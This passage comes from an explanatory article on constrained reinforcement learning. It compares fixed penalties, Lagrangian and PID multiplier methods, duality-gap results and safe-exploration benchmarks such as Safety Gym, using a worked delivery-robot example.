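where the dots are derivatives with respect to training time. This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring, with A as the friction. A is the curvature of the penalised loss, −J + λJ_C. If the delivery robot adjusts p directly, its return and its cost are both straight lines in p, so A is zero and nothing damps the oscillation.

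Stooke and colleagues add the two other terms of a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_P × (current excess) + K_D × (latest change in cost)).

The proportional term responds as soon as the policy breaches the limit. In the spring equation, it adds a friction term, K_P(dg/dx)², that is never negative. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the policy reaches the limit, though it can make training unstable.

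In the invented example, keeping K_I at 0.2 and adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.2 stops the oscillation:

| Update | Cost, integral term only | Multiplier | Cost with proportional term | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 35 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 4 | 25 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 25 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 25 | 2 |

The cost still exceeds the limit twice, because even the proportional term can respond only after a measurement. Real training is also noisier, and the cost will not settle so neatly.

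In a Safety Gym task where the standard method oscillated throughout training, Stooke and colleagues found that PID control damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. Sootla and colleagues, however, saw no significant difference between PID control and a standard Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after much tuning. Belouadah and colleagues had mixed results. On a hopping robot, PID control achieved a return of 1,579, against 607 for the standard method. When a simulated car had to reach a goal, PID control kept the average cost at 24.6, just under the limit, but its return was only 6.2, while the standard method achieved 27.7 at a cost of 26.8. PID control has three coefficients to tune instead of one learning rate, and values that suit one task may work badly on another.

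### Are Lagrangian methods penalty methods?

Researchers disagree on how to classify these methods. The multiplier is constant during a policy update, so the gradient is the same as for a loss with a fixed penalty. Over the course of training, though, the multiplier stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when the cost is below the limit and the multiplier is zero. These are conditions for solving the constrained problem.

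Researchers don't always agree on whether an algorithm is a penalty method or a Lagrangian one. APPO, for example, adds a quadratic penalty to a Lagrangian method. Belouadah and colleagues discuss it with the penalty methods, while Dey and colleagues list it with the Lagrangian ones. P2BPO counts as a penalty method, but it adjusts its overall weight with the same formula that Lagrangian methods use for the multiplier λ.

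Whether the designer fixes the penalty or the limit matters more than whether the method is called a penalty or a constraint. When the shortcut's reward rose from 10 to 12, a fixed fine of 50 no longer deterred the delivery robot. A Lagrangian method would instead raise the multiplier from 40 towards 60 and keep the target at 0.02 bumps per trip. Lagrangian methods combine the stated limit of a CMDP with the updates of a penalty method, which need little computation. The arguments about auditing a limit apply to them, but so does the objection that penalties do not keep an agent safe while it learns.

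### When a large enough fine is exact

Fixed penalties have their strongest theoretical support when the rule is absolute. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that must never enter a set of failure states. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever, much like the safe set that a shield computes. A system can leave the kernel well before it fails.

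The theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, the rewards are bounded, and failure occurs within some maximum time T_f after the system leaves the viability kernel. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty threshold above which every optimal controller avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much reward as the best safe controller. In theory, increasing the penalty further does no harm.

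A controller that stays in the viability kernel never incurs the penalty, so its return does not depend on the size of the penalty. A controller that leaves incurs the penalty within T_f steps. It can collect only a limited amount of reward before then, and discounting multiplies the penalty by no less than γ^(T_f). A large enough penalty therefore makes leaving worse than every safe option. Under these stricter conditions, a finite penalty gives the exact constrained solution, which Sauté's finite penalty only approximates.

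The required fine can be large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the theorem's formula implies that it is enough for the fine to exceed

[(1 − γ^(T_f + 1))/(1 − γ) + 1/γ]/γ^(T_f).

With γ = 0.9, this is about 23 if failure follows within 10 steps and about 2,150 if it can take 50. Designers should therefore penalise the earliest sign that failure has become unavoidable, such as tipping past the point of recovery, rather than waiting until the robot hits the floor.

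The size of the penalty needed also depends on the task's rewards. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the satellite earns reward only for holding its target position, any positive penalty is enough to prevent both failures. If it earns reward for being near the target height at any speed, it can gain more reward by flying through that height too fast to recover, and the penalty has to be 111. Engineers often add rewards of this second kind because they make learning easier.

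The theorem does not cover rules that allow some risk, such as the delivery robot's limit of 0.02 bumps per trip. It also assumes that the algorithm finds the true optimal values. A neural network's value estimate for a safe state can change when training lowers its estimate for a similar unsafe state, so a penalty could also affect behaviour inside the viability kernel. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough in that case.

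### Fines and random exploration

Many current algorithms also add an entropy bonus to the objective, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. A temperature parameter controls the size of the bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that no finite penalty is exact with such a bonus, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones.

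Suppose an agent has one safe action and one fatal action that are otherwise equally good. The optimal probability of the fatal action is

1/(1 + e^(fine/temperature)).

With a fine of 5 and a temperature of 1, the probability of the unsafe action is about 0.7 per cent. Raising the temperature to 5 increases it to 27 per cent, and the fine must then rise to 25 to bring it back to 0.7 per cent. The 2025 paper proves that a large enough fine can make the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer likes and bring the policy equally close to the best safe one. Once the fine exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is always safe. An operator can therefore train with random exploration and then deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action.

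The entropy bonus can improve safety. Fewer actions are safe close to a hazard, so a policy rewarded for varying its actions stays further away. The researchers trained a simulated pendulum to lean towards an angle from which it could not recover, with a penalty for falling past 90 degrees. At higher temperatures it stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances than those in training, but it earned less reward. With a hopping robot, high temperatures sometimes produced a policy that stood still.

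### A separate weight for each state

Very large penalties make neural networks hard to train, even when the penalties are harmless in theory. The augmented Lagrangian, a classic optimisation method, combines an adjustable multiplier with a moderate quadratic penalty, so that neither has to be very large. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to constraints that must hold from every starting state. An ordinary multiplier gives the constraint the same weight in every state, which can make a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Their method trains a network to output a multiplier λ(x) for each state x.

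Let F(x) be the expected discounted number of unsafe steps after state x. The strict rule is F(x) ≤ 0. The loss for each state includes

(1/2ρ)[max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))² − λ(x)²],

where ρ sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. The slope of this term with respect to F(x) is max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)). If λ(x) is 2, ρ is 5 and F(x) is 0.3, the weight on the cost is 3.5 straight away, before the multiplier has changed. The quadratic penalty thus makes up for the multiplier's delay, much as the proportional term does in PID control. The network then trains towards 3.5 as its new output for that state.

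Training towards an explicit target matters because a network generalises. An update that only pushes the multiplier up at one dangerous state may also raise it at safe states nearby, or erase what the network had learned about other hazards. Zhang and colleagues found that a version of their method with such direct updates oscillated more. Across eight simulated tasks, the full method achieved the best overall balance of return and cost among the algorithms they tested. Its multipliers could also be read as a map of risk, rising around each obstacle as a robot moved faster and needed more room to brake.

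The convergence proof, however, assumes that the networks can represent the required functions exactly, that the return is a concave function of the policy, and that each F(x) is a convex function of the policy. Neural-network policies do not generally satisfy the last two assumptions.

The experiments also relaxed the strict rule to F(x) ≤ 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too cautious. With a limit of zero, F(x) can never be below the limit, so a multiplier could rise but never fall. The relaxed limit permits a 10 per cent chance of one immediate unsafe step. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues used, it also permits one unsafe step that is certain to happen about 230 steps later.

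## Whether a penalty can reproduce a constraint

When a Lagrangian method works well, its multiplier eventually stops changing. A designer could then drop the limit, use the final multiplier as a fixed penalty weight, and train future agents with an ordinary algorithm, but this does not work for every task. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) seems to support the plan, because it proves that the constrained problem and the best penalised problem have the same optimal value. However, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, describes a simple task that no fixed weight solves, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* contains another.

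These results are compatible because the theorem concerns the best value, while the designer needs a policy. Even at the right weight, many policies can tie for the best penalised value, and some of them break the limit.

### Why the values agree

With a penalty of weight λ, a policy's score is J − λ(J_C − d), its return J minus λ times the amount by which J_C exceeds the limit d. For any λ ≥ 0, the highest score over all policies is an upper bound on the return of every feasible policy, because the second term never lowers a feasible policy's score. The dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best return of any feasible policy.

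For the delivery robot, the highest score is

6 + 0.02λ + max(0, 4 − 0.1λ).

The bound is 10 at λ = 0, 8.4 at λ = 20, 6.8 at λ = 40 and 7.2 at λ = 60. The lowest bound, 6.8, equals what the best feasible policy earns, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for every CMDP with bounded rewards in which some policy meets the limits with room to spare. This is surprising because the return in tasks with several steps is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a gap. The proof uses occupancy measures instead. If a coin toss at the start of each episode chooses between the best policies for two different limits, the expected return and cost are the averages of the two policies' returns and costs. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, a single policy without memory can produce the same return and cost as the coin toss.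 The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit. At any interior point, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it from above, and the slope of that line is the optimal multiplier.

The delivery robot's best return is 6 + 40d for any limit d from 0 to 0.1, which is a straight line with slope 40. With a penalty weight of 40, the best policies for all these limits therefore have the same penalized return, so the penalty cannot distinguish a limit of 0.02 from the others.

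### Why the policies can differ

The two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has the same problem. The agent should maximise its main reward while keeping the average of a second reward at or above 0. An episode starts in the left-hand state with probability 0.8, and only the first action counts because the discount factor is 0. Moving right from the left-hand state earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. Staying left earns 0 on both, and starting on the right earns 1 on both.

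If p is the probability of staying left, the main reward averages 1 − 0.8p and the other averages 0.8p − 0.6. The constraint requires p ≥ 0.75, so the best feasible policy has p = 0.75 and earns 0.4. Now replace the constraint with a weight w on the second reward. The sum is

1 − 0.6w + 0.8(w − 1)p,

and the best policy depends on w as follows:

| Weight | Best policy | Main reward | Second reward (must be at least 0) |
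|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always move right | 1 | −0.6 |
| Exactly 1 | Any p from 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| Above 1 | Always stay left | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At w = 1 the sum is 0.4 for every p. This equals the best constrained return, as the theorem requires, but maximizing the sum does not single out p = 0.75. The gradient is also zero everywhere, so a policy gradient method leaves the policy where it started.

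Ties like this are unavoidable whenever the constrained optimum has to randomise, because an MDP with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. At the optimal weight, that policy must tie with the constrained solution, even though it doesn't solve the constrained problem. The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy wins equally often, but only the random one leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, the constrained solution is the one that would keep its score if someone chose the weight again.

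How much this matters in practice depends on the task. With n constraints, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. With one constraint, the solution can therefore mix two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. In a large task, these two policies may have similar costs, and a designer could settle for the safer one. The delivery robot makes its only choice in one state, so its two policies are never taking the shortcut and always taking it.

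Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every constrained optimum is among the best policies at the optimal penalty weight. So if only one policy is best at that weight, a fixed penalty reproduces the constraint. This can happen when the trade-off between reward and cost is curved. Suppose the robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1 in the yard, with a return of 8v − 4v² and 0.1v expected bumps. With a limit of 0.05 expected bumps, the best speed is 0.5. A penalty of 40 per bump changes the objective to 4v − 4v², which is highest only at v = 0.5. A slightly wrong weight has little effect, since a penalty of 44 gives a speed of 0.45.

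An entropy bonus curves the objective in a similar way. With a temperature of 1 and a penalty of about 53.9 per bump, the original delivery robot's only optimum is p = 0.2. In longer tasks, though, the bonus also randomises choices that should be deterministic.

### Switching between policies

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a patrol task in which an agent has to watch two regions, R₁ and R₂, with a state R₀ between them. From R₀ the agent must enter one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or go back to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at R₀. The agent can solve the task by choosing between the available actions with equal probability, because it then spends a third of its time in each state.

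Suppose the designer replaces the requirements with a reward for each step in a region, alongside a reward of 1 for each step at R₀. If both region rewards are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ at every opportunity. It then spends half its time there, so at least one region gets a quarter of its time or less. If either region reward is above 1, the agent goes to the region with the larger reward and stays there. If both are exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward.

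Memory can replace randomness here. An agent that remembered its last visit could spend two steps in R₁, one at R₀, two in R₂, one at R₀, and so on, which also gives each state a third of its time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add memory by including the Lagrange multipliers in the state. During training, the algorithm samples many multiplier values and learns a policy that does well for each of them. The multipliers adapt only when the agent is in use. After every batch of steps, the agent applies the usual Lagrangian update with step size η, so the multiplier of a neglected region grows until the policy switches to that region.

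The agent provably meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far the reward in one step can be from the required level. The proof assumes that some policy meets the requirements by some margin and that each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's averages. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs.

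The guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, not any single policy. In the two-region patrol, the agent's policy at R₁ was either to leave every time or to stay every time. Neither policy meets the requirements, and only the average over 1,000 batches came to one third. Ordinary Lagrangian training also switches between policies, but more slowly, because the network has to relearn its policy after each switch. In the same task, the multiplier for R₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 updates, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000.

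A developer therefore cannot always stop Lagrangian training and deploy the latest policy. For the delivery robot, that policy might take the shortcut on every trip. The developer could save all the policies from training and pick one at random for each trip, but if the policies are neural networks, this requires storing every set of parameters. Switching is also better suited to patrols than to safety. A patrol can neglect a region for a while and make up for it later, but a robot that alternated between long runs of shortcut and road trips would put people in the yard at much greater risk during the shortcut runs.

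*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proposes adjusting the multiplier faster than the policy so that learning settles on one policy. In a noiseless simulation with one state and two actions, the agent had to take the costlier action at least half the time. With the faster multiplier, its probability of taking that action converged to one half. When the policy changed faster, the multiplier converged but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. Most published methods with two speeds change the policy faster. The post does not prove that the faster multiplier works in general.

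A fast multiplier behaves much like a penalty on the excess over the limit, since it rises soon after the policy crosses the limit and falls soon after the policy returns within it. The results about fixed weights do not apply to such a multiplier, nor to P3O's kinked penalty or the barrier in *IPO*, which are both nonlinear in the expected cost.

### When the policy cannot mix

The zero-gap theorem relies on mixing policies, so a gap can appear when the agent cannot mix them. Suppose an operator requires the delivery robot to take the same route on every trip. The only feasible policy is then the road, with a return of 6, but the lowest bound from the dual problem is still 6.8, which leaves a gap of 0.8. Any penalty above 40 still makes the robot correctly choose the road. A zero gap is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a fixed penalty to give the right policy.

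For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the dual value remains close to the best constrained return if the network can approximate every policy well. Let ε be the largest total error in the action probabilities in any state. The dual value is then at most

(B₀ + ΛB)ε/(1 − γ)

below the best constrained return. Here B₀ and B bound the main reward and the constraint rewards per step, and Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter problem. With B₀ = B = 1, Λ = 2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 3, on a scale where the largest possible return is 100.

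Many networks do not meet this condition. Paternain and colleagues point out that networks often output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network cannot represent a policy that steers a car left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, but never straight into it. In a grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the researchers forced the policy to act the same way across each group of neighbouring cells. The gap grew with group size, and the agent could not learn a successful policy with the largest groups.

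Ramirez and colleagues examine deep learning in general, where training usually produces a single model rather than a mixture of several. In their example, they minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. A fixed penalty changes the objective to cos x + c sin x. This function is concave, so its minimum lies at one end of the range. For c below 1 the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and for c above 1 it is at x = 0, which uses none of the allowed 0.5. At c = 1 both ends have a value of 1 and the constrained solution has a value of 1.37, so it does not tie for best as the solution did in the two-state example.

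An agent that could choose x at random would do better than this solution. Choosing 0 half the time and π/2 the other half gives an average sine of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average cosine of 0.5 instead of 0.87. Mixtures like this close the gap in reinforcement learning. The example therefore applies to ordinary deep learning and to agents with restricted policies. In a CMDP with unrestricted policies, the obstacle is ties between policies.

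A Lagrangian method found the solution at all eight limits that Ramirez and colleagues tried, but it needed a strong proportional term like the one in PID control. With the standard update, x either oscillated or got stuck at one end of its range. At the optimal multiplier, the solution is a maximum of the penalised objective, so an algorithm that minimises that objective moves away from the solution.

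### The cost of finding a weight

Even when a suitable weight exists, the designer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half from each of two classes, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 values from 0 to 100, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier.

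None of the 20 penalty weights brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The average was between 50 and 54 per cent with the 14 smallest weights and at least 75 per cent with the six largest. With the multiplier, the average hit the target for 15 of the 20 step sizes, at an accuracy of 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty weight that came closest. The multiplier missed the target with the five smallest step sizes, one of which was zero and so left the multiplier unchanged.

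The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two neighbouring weights in the test, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might find a weight that works. The experiment is therefore evidence about how hard weights are to tune, not about what penalties can express. Step sizes from about 0.002 to 100 all worked, whereas the useful weights lay in a narrow range that the researchers could not have known beforehand.

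In another test, the goal was a network with at most half its weights active. It took seven training runs to find a penalty that came within a percentage point of that level. Adding a multiplier slowed a single run by less than 2 per cent in this test and by about 5 per cent in the classification test. However, all seven networks in the penalty search had a training accuracy above 99.9 per cent, so missing the target did little harm to accuracy.

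Fixed penalties are still simpler to use, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. Ramirez and colleagues reply that Lagrangian methods can use most of the same training tools, and that an acceptable trade-off is not enough when a requirement must be met. They also value a stated limit because others can check it.

A more serious objection is that Lagrangian methods bring noise, oscillation and extra tuning. Ramirez and colleagues answer that a penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that the difficulty remains because the weight is hard to choose. This is partly convincing, but a fixed loss gives the optimiser an unchanging target, and their own cosine example failed without enough damping. They also concede that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, though penalties have the same weakness.

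### Failure states and uncertain dynamics

The ties in the delivery robot's problem arise because the limit allows some bumps. If the robot may never bump into anyone, the best policy is p = 0, which is also the only optimal policy under any penalty above 40. This agrees with the earlier result that a large enough penalty is exact for failure states when the dynamics are deterministic.

All these results assume a single set of transition probabilities, whether or not the agent knows them. A designer who is unsure of the dynamics may want a policy that meets its limits under every plausible model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a duality gap can appear under this requirement, even if the agent can randomise its actions.

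One example has two states, which could be a base and an outpost. At the base, the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. From the outpost it always returns to the base. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at the base. Each step at the outpost counts 1 towards a separate discounted total, which must reach a set minimum. The worst case for the return is that attempts to leave succeed often, while the worst case for the requirement is that they succeed rarely, so the designer has to judge the same policy by two different models.

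With a discount factor of 0.5 and a requirement of 1/9, which is half the largest total that any policy can guarantee, the best policy tries to leave on 47 per cent of its steps at the base. Its worst-case return is 1.70, while the dual value is about 1.73. Tossing a coin at the start of each episode to choose between always staying and always trying to leave would achieve 1.73 and meet the requirement. But no single memoryless policy matches that mixture under both models, so the last step of the zero-gap proof fails. Ma and colleagues note that other researchers have proved a zero gap for a different set of policies.

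The gap in this example is less than 2 per cent of the return, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Lagrangian methods may still give good results despite a gap. Their own algorithm avoids multipliers. If the policy fails a requirement, the algorithm improves the policy on that requirement. Otherwise, it tries to beat the best return so far from a policy that met every requirement. In theory, it comes close to the best policy, with an error that grows with the range of plausible models. In a grid world, it learned a longer path that stayed safe when the ground became slippery, while a similar algorithm that ignored uncertainty learned the shortest path.

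### Can one reward express every goal?

Computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. If this were true of safety rules, a designer would never need a separate limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concludes that the hypothesis is too restrictive for problems with constraints on expected totals, because combining the rewards with fixed weights is not enough.

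That argument covers weighted sums, but *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, by Skalse and Abate, shows that inventing an entirely different reward does not help. The paper treats a task as a ranking of all policies and considers rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If any such reward reproduces a ranking based on several objectives, then a weighted sum of the original rewards reproduces it too. No such reward reproduces a ranking that puts meeting a limit first and the main reward second, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

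For the delivery robot, the policy with p = 0.2 ranks first, followed by policies with smaller p down to 0, and then by all policies with p above 0.2. Expected return is linear in p whatever the rewards, so it cannot produce this ranking.

Requiring a reward to rank every policy correctly is a strict test. Skalse and Abate note that if the designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, some reward will make it so, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They prefer the stricter test because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimum, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly. They also describe work by Miura (2022), whose test only separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. Even by that standard, CMDPs can express more tasks than a single reward.

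*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines which goals a single reward can express. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and proves that a suitable reward exists exactly when these preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth is roughly that adding the same first step to two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, which may depend on that step.

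Constraints can violate independence, one of the standard axioms. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A when both choices carry the same chance of getting a third option C instead. Suppose an operator holds the delivery robot to its limit of 0.02. The operator prefers always taking the road to always taking the shortcut, because always taking the shortcut breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot must take the road on four trips in five, so the operator's choice affects only the remaining trip. Choosing the road then gives a return of 6, while choosing the shortcut gives 6.8 and meets the limit, so the operator prefers the shortcut. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal with two-step histories.

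The axiom has some appeal in this case. A bump hurts the person in the yard just as much when the robot's other trips are safe, which supports a fixed price per bump. An average limit makes more sense when someone else has set an acceptable accident rate, or when nobody can say how much reward a bump is worth. Other harms, such as a drug overdose, have a threshold within a single episode, and the designer can handle these with a budget variable, as in *Sauté RL*.

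Algorithms for a single reward remain useful even when one reward cannot express the goal. Lagrangian methods and the method that adds the multipliers to the state both use them to improve the policy for the current weights.

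## Which methods keep costs within the limit during training

A penalty or a constraint determines which policy training should end with, but the agent tries many worse policies on the way there. In a simulator those policies hurt no one, so only the final one matters, but every violation counts when the agent trains in the real world. Ray and colleagues expect more training to move into the real world, because very complex systems and interactions with people are hard to simulate.

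### Measuring safety during training

Three quantities describe a training run: the final reward, the final cost, and the costs incurred during training. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmarks report only the reward and cost of the final policy. Two runs can match on both even if one caused far more accidents during training.

Researchers measure the costs along the way in two main ways. Milosevic and colleagues use cost regret, which for a single limit is

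Σₖ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d),

where πₖ is the policy at training iteration k. Ray and colleagues use the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps.

Two runs can have the same cost rate but different cost regret, or the reverse. In the earlier example of an overshooting Lagrange multiplier, the cost cycles through 20, 30, 35, 30, 20 and 15, with a limit of 25. The average is 25, so the cost rate is the same as in a run that stays at 25 throughout, but the cost regret is 5 + 10 + 5 = 20 per cycle, compared with zero for the steady run. Conversely, cost regret is zero for both a steady cost of 5 and a steady cost of 25, although the second run has five times as many unsafe events.

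Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate because a lower rate always means that fewer unsafe things happened. They acknowledge that it hides oscillations and that averaging over a long run can hide a bad start. Cost regret makes more sense if costs below the limit are acceptable. Neither measure shows whether a few episodes were much more dangerous than the rest, because both use averages.

### The first tests of CPO

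In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, an agent earns reward for running around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip through the middle. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 3 to either side of the centre. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

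The researchers trained a point-like agent and Ant on both tasks, and a humanoid robot on Circle only. They used five random seeds for the point agent and ten for the others. For comparison, they built a Lagrangian method that uses the same trust-region updates as CPO but adjusts its multiplier gradually.

CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in all five experiments and kept it close to the limit afterwards. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. In Ant-Circle it roughly met the limit for about 350 iterations, until the robot learned to run. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the point agent safe, but could greatly reduce its reward.

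Most of these learning curves show the shaped cost, which includes the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state, because the algorithms constrained that quantity. In a separate test of the true cost, CPO nearly met the limit without cost shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess.

Achiam and colleagues also trained agents with fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. In Ant-Circle, agents trained with a weight of 1 pursued reward but incurred very high costs. Those trained with a weight of 5 kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. However, the researchers tested only three weights, and one between 1 and 5 might have worked.

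### Safety Gym reverses the result

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian methods again in 2019 and reached the opposite conclusion. They used Safety Gym, which has 18 tasks with safety costs. In each task, one of three robots (Point, Car or the four-legged Doggo) moves to a series of goals, presses buttons or pushes a box, at one of two difficulty levels. The layout changes every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

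The researchers trained each algorithm with three seeds per task, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. The table gives results relative to PPO without a safety rule, which scores 1 on every measure. "Excess" is how far the final cost is over the limit.

| Method | All tasks: reward | Excess | Cost rate | Doggo: reward | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no safety rule | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
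| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.000 | 0.021 |

CPO removed only about 40 per cent of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed about 98 per cent. The Lagrangian methods also had much lower costs over the whole of training, where CPO was supposed to have the advantage. But they earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward, while CPO earned more than three quarters.

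Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the limit above any agent that doesn't. By this rule, Lagrangian PPO ranks above CPO on the Doggo tasks, even though it didn't learn to do anything useful. The rule makes sense for a firm safety requirement, but it can favor an algorithm that produces a robot that barely moves. None of the constrained algorithms both controlled Doggo well and kept it safe.

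CPO did much worse in Ray and colleagues' experiments than it had in 2017. They conclude that approximation errors kept it from meeting the limit, and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out cost shaping, which probably made CPO less safe. But this cannot easily explain the whole difference, since CPO came close to its limits without shaping in 2017.

Noisier cost estimates may also have contributed. The 2017 experiments used batches of about 200 episodes for Ant-Circle and 50 for the humanoid. Safety Gym used batches of 30 episodes for Point and Car and 60 for Doggo, and its random layouts made costs vary more between episodes. This noise affects CPO's updates directly, whereas a Lagrange multiplier averages out some of it. The researchers did not test this explanation.

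### Ten algorithms compared by cost regret

In 2025, Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO, whose trust region narrows near the limit, with nine other algorithms. They used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark that has similar navigation tasks and also tasks in which running robots incur costs for moving too fast. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with five seeds.

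The table shows three of these tasks. In Ant, the agent has to run without going too fast. In PointGoal, it navigates among hazards, and in CarButton, a car presses buttons among obstacles. CUP is a method that uses Lagrange multipliers to project its updates back towards the limit.

| Method | Ant: reward | Cost regret | PointGoal: reward | Cost regret | CarButton: reward | Cost regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
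| Lagrangian PPO | 3,211 | 1,768 | 9.4 | 5,136 | 0.3 | 22,554 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 3,002 | 2,774 | 18.5 | 4,095 | 0.0 | 10,343 |
| PID Lagrangian | 3,205 | 1,417 | 6.1 | 2,234 | −1.2 | 3,256 |
| CUP | 3,092 | 3,161 | 22.4 | 11,716 | 2.3 | 23,726 |
| CPO | 3,107 | 1,324 | 20.4 | 2,532 | 1.1 | 6,067 |
| PCPO | 1,710 | 251 | 18.8 | 2,674 | 0.1 | 7,334 |
| C-TRPO | 3,099 | 244 | 20.9 | 2,460 | 1.0 | 6,300 |
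| P3O | 3,123 | 11 | 5.7 | 1,215 | 0.2 | 12,134 |

Averaged over all eight tasks, P3O had the lowest cost regret. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this to the wide margin it keeps below the limit, which they say reduces its reward. The individual results show this loss of reward on navigation tasks. On RacecarCircle, in which a car drives in circles, P3O earned 0.9 while C-TRPO earned 30.3. On the four running tasks, P3O earned about as much as C-TRPO or slightly more, and on three of them it had much lower cost regret. The main exception to P3O's good safety record is CarButton, where its cost regret was twice that of CPO and it earned almost no reward.

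C-TRPO's advantage over CPO also depends on the task. Its cost regret was 70 to 91 per cent lower on three of the running tasks and 35 per cent lower on RacecarCircle. On PointGoal and a similar task, PointPush, the difference was about 3 per cent, and on CarButton and the humanoid running task C-TRPO did slightly worse. An untrained robot can hardly run, so it probably starts below its speed limit, where C-TRPO's barrier can slow its approach to the limit. In a navigation task, even random movement can take a robot into a hazard, so the first policies may exceed the cost limit. If they do, the barrier has no effect until recovery steps have brought the cost down.

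Across all tasks, C-TRPO's final policies met the limit on average, while those of CPO and CUP did not. But C-TRPO's final costs on PointGoal (29.6), PointPush (27.1) and CarButton (36.8) were above the usual limit of 25 for these tasks.

CPO had lower cost regret than either standard Lagrangian method on all eight tasks, although its cost rate in Safety Gym was more than twice theirs. The choice of measure may explain part of this difference. If a Lagrangian method first exceeds the cost limit and then becomes too cautious, the cautious period offsets the excess in its cost rate but not in its cost regret. The studies also used different tasks and implementations, so they do not establish which kind of method is safer during training. The evidence is clearer for PID control, which had lower cost regret than standard Lagrangian PPO on all eight tasks.

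### Returning to safety faster

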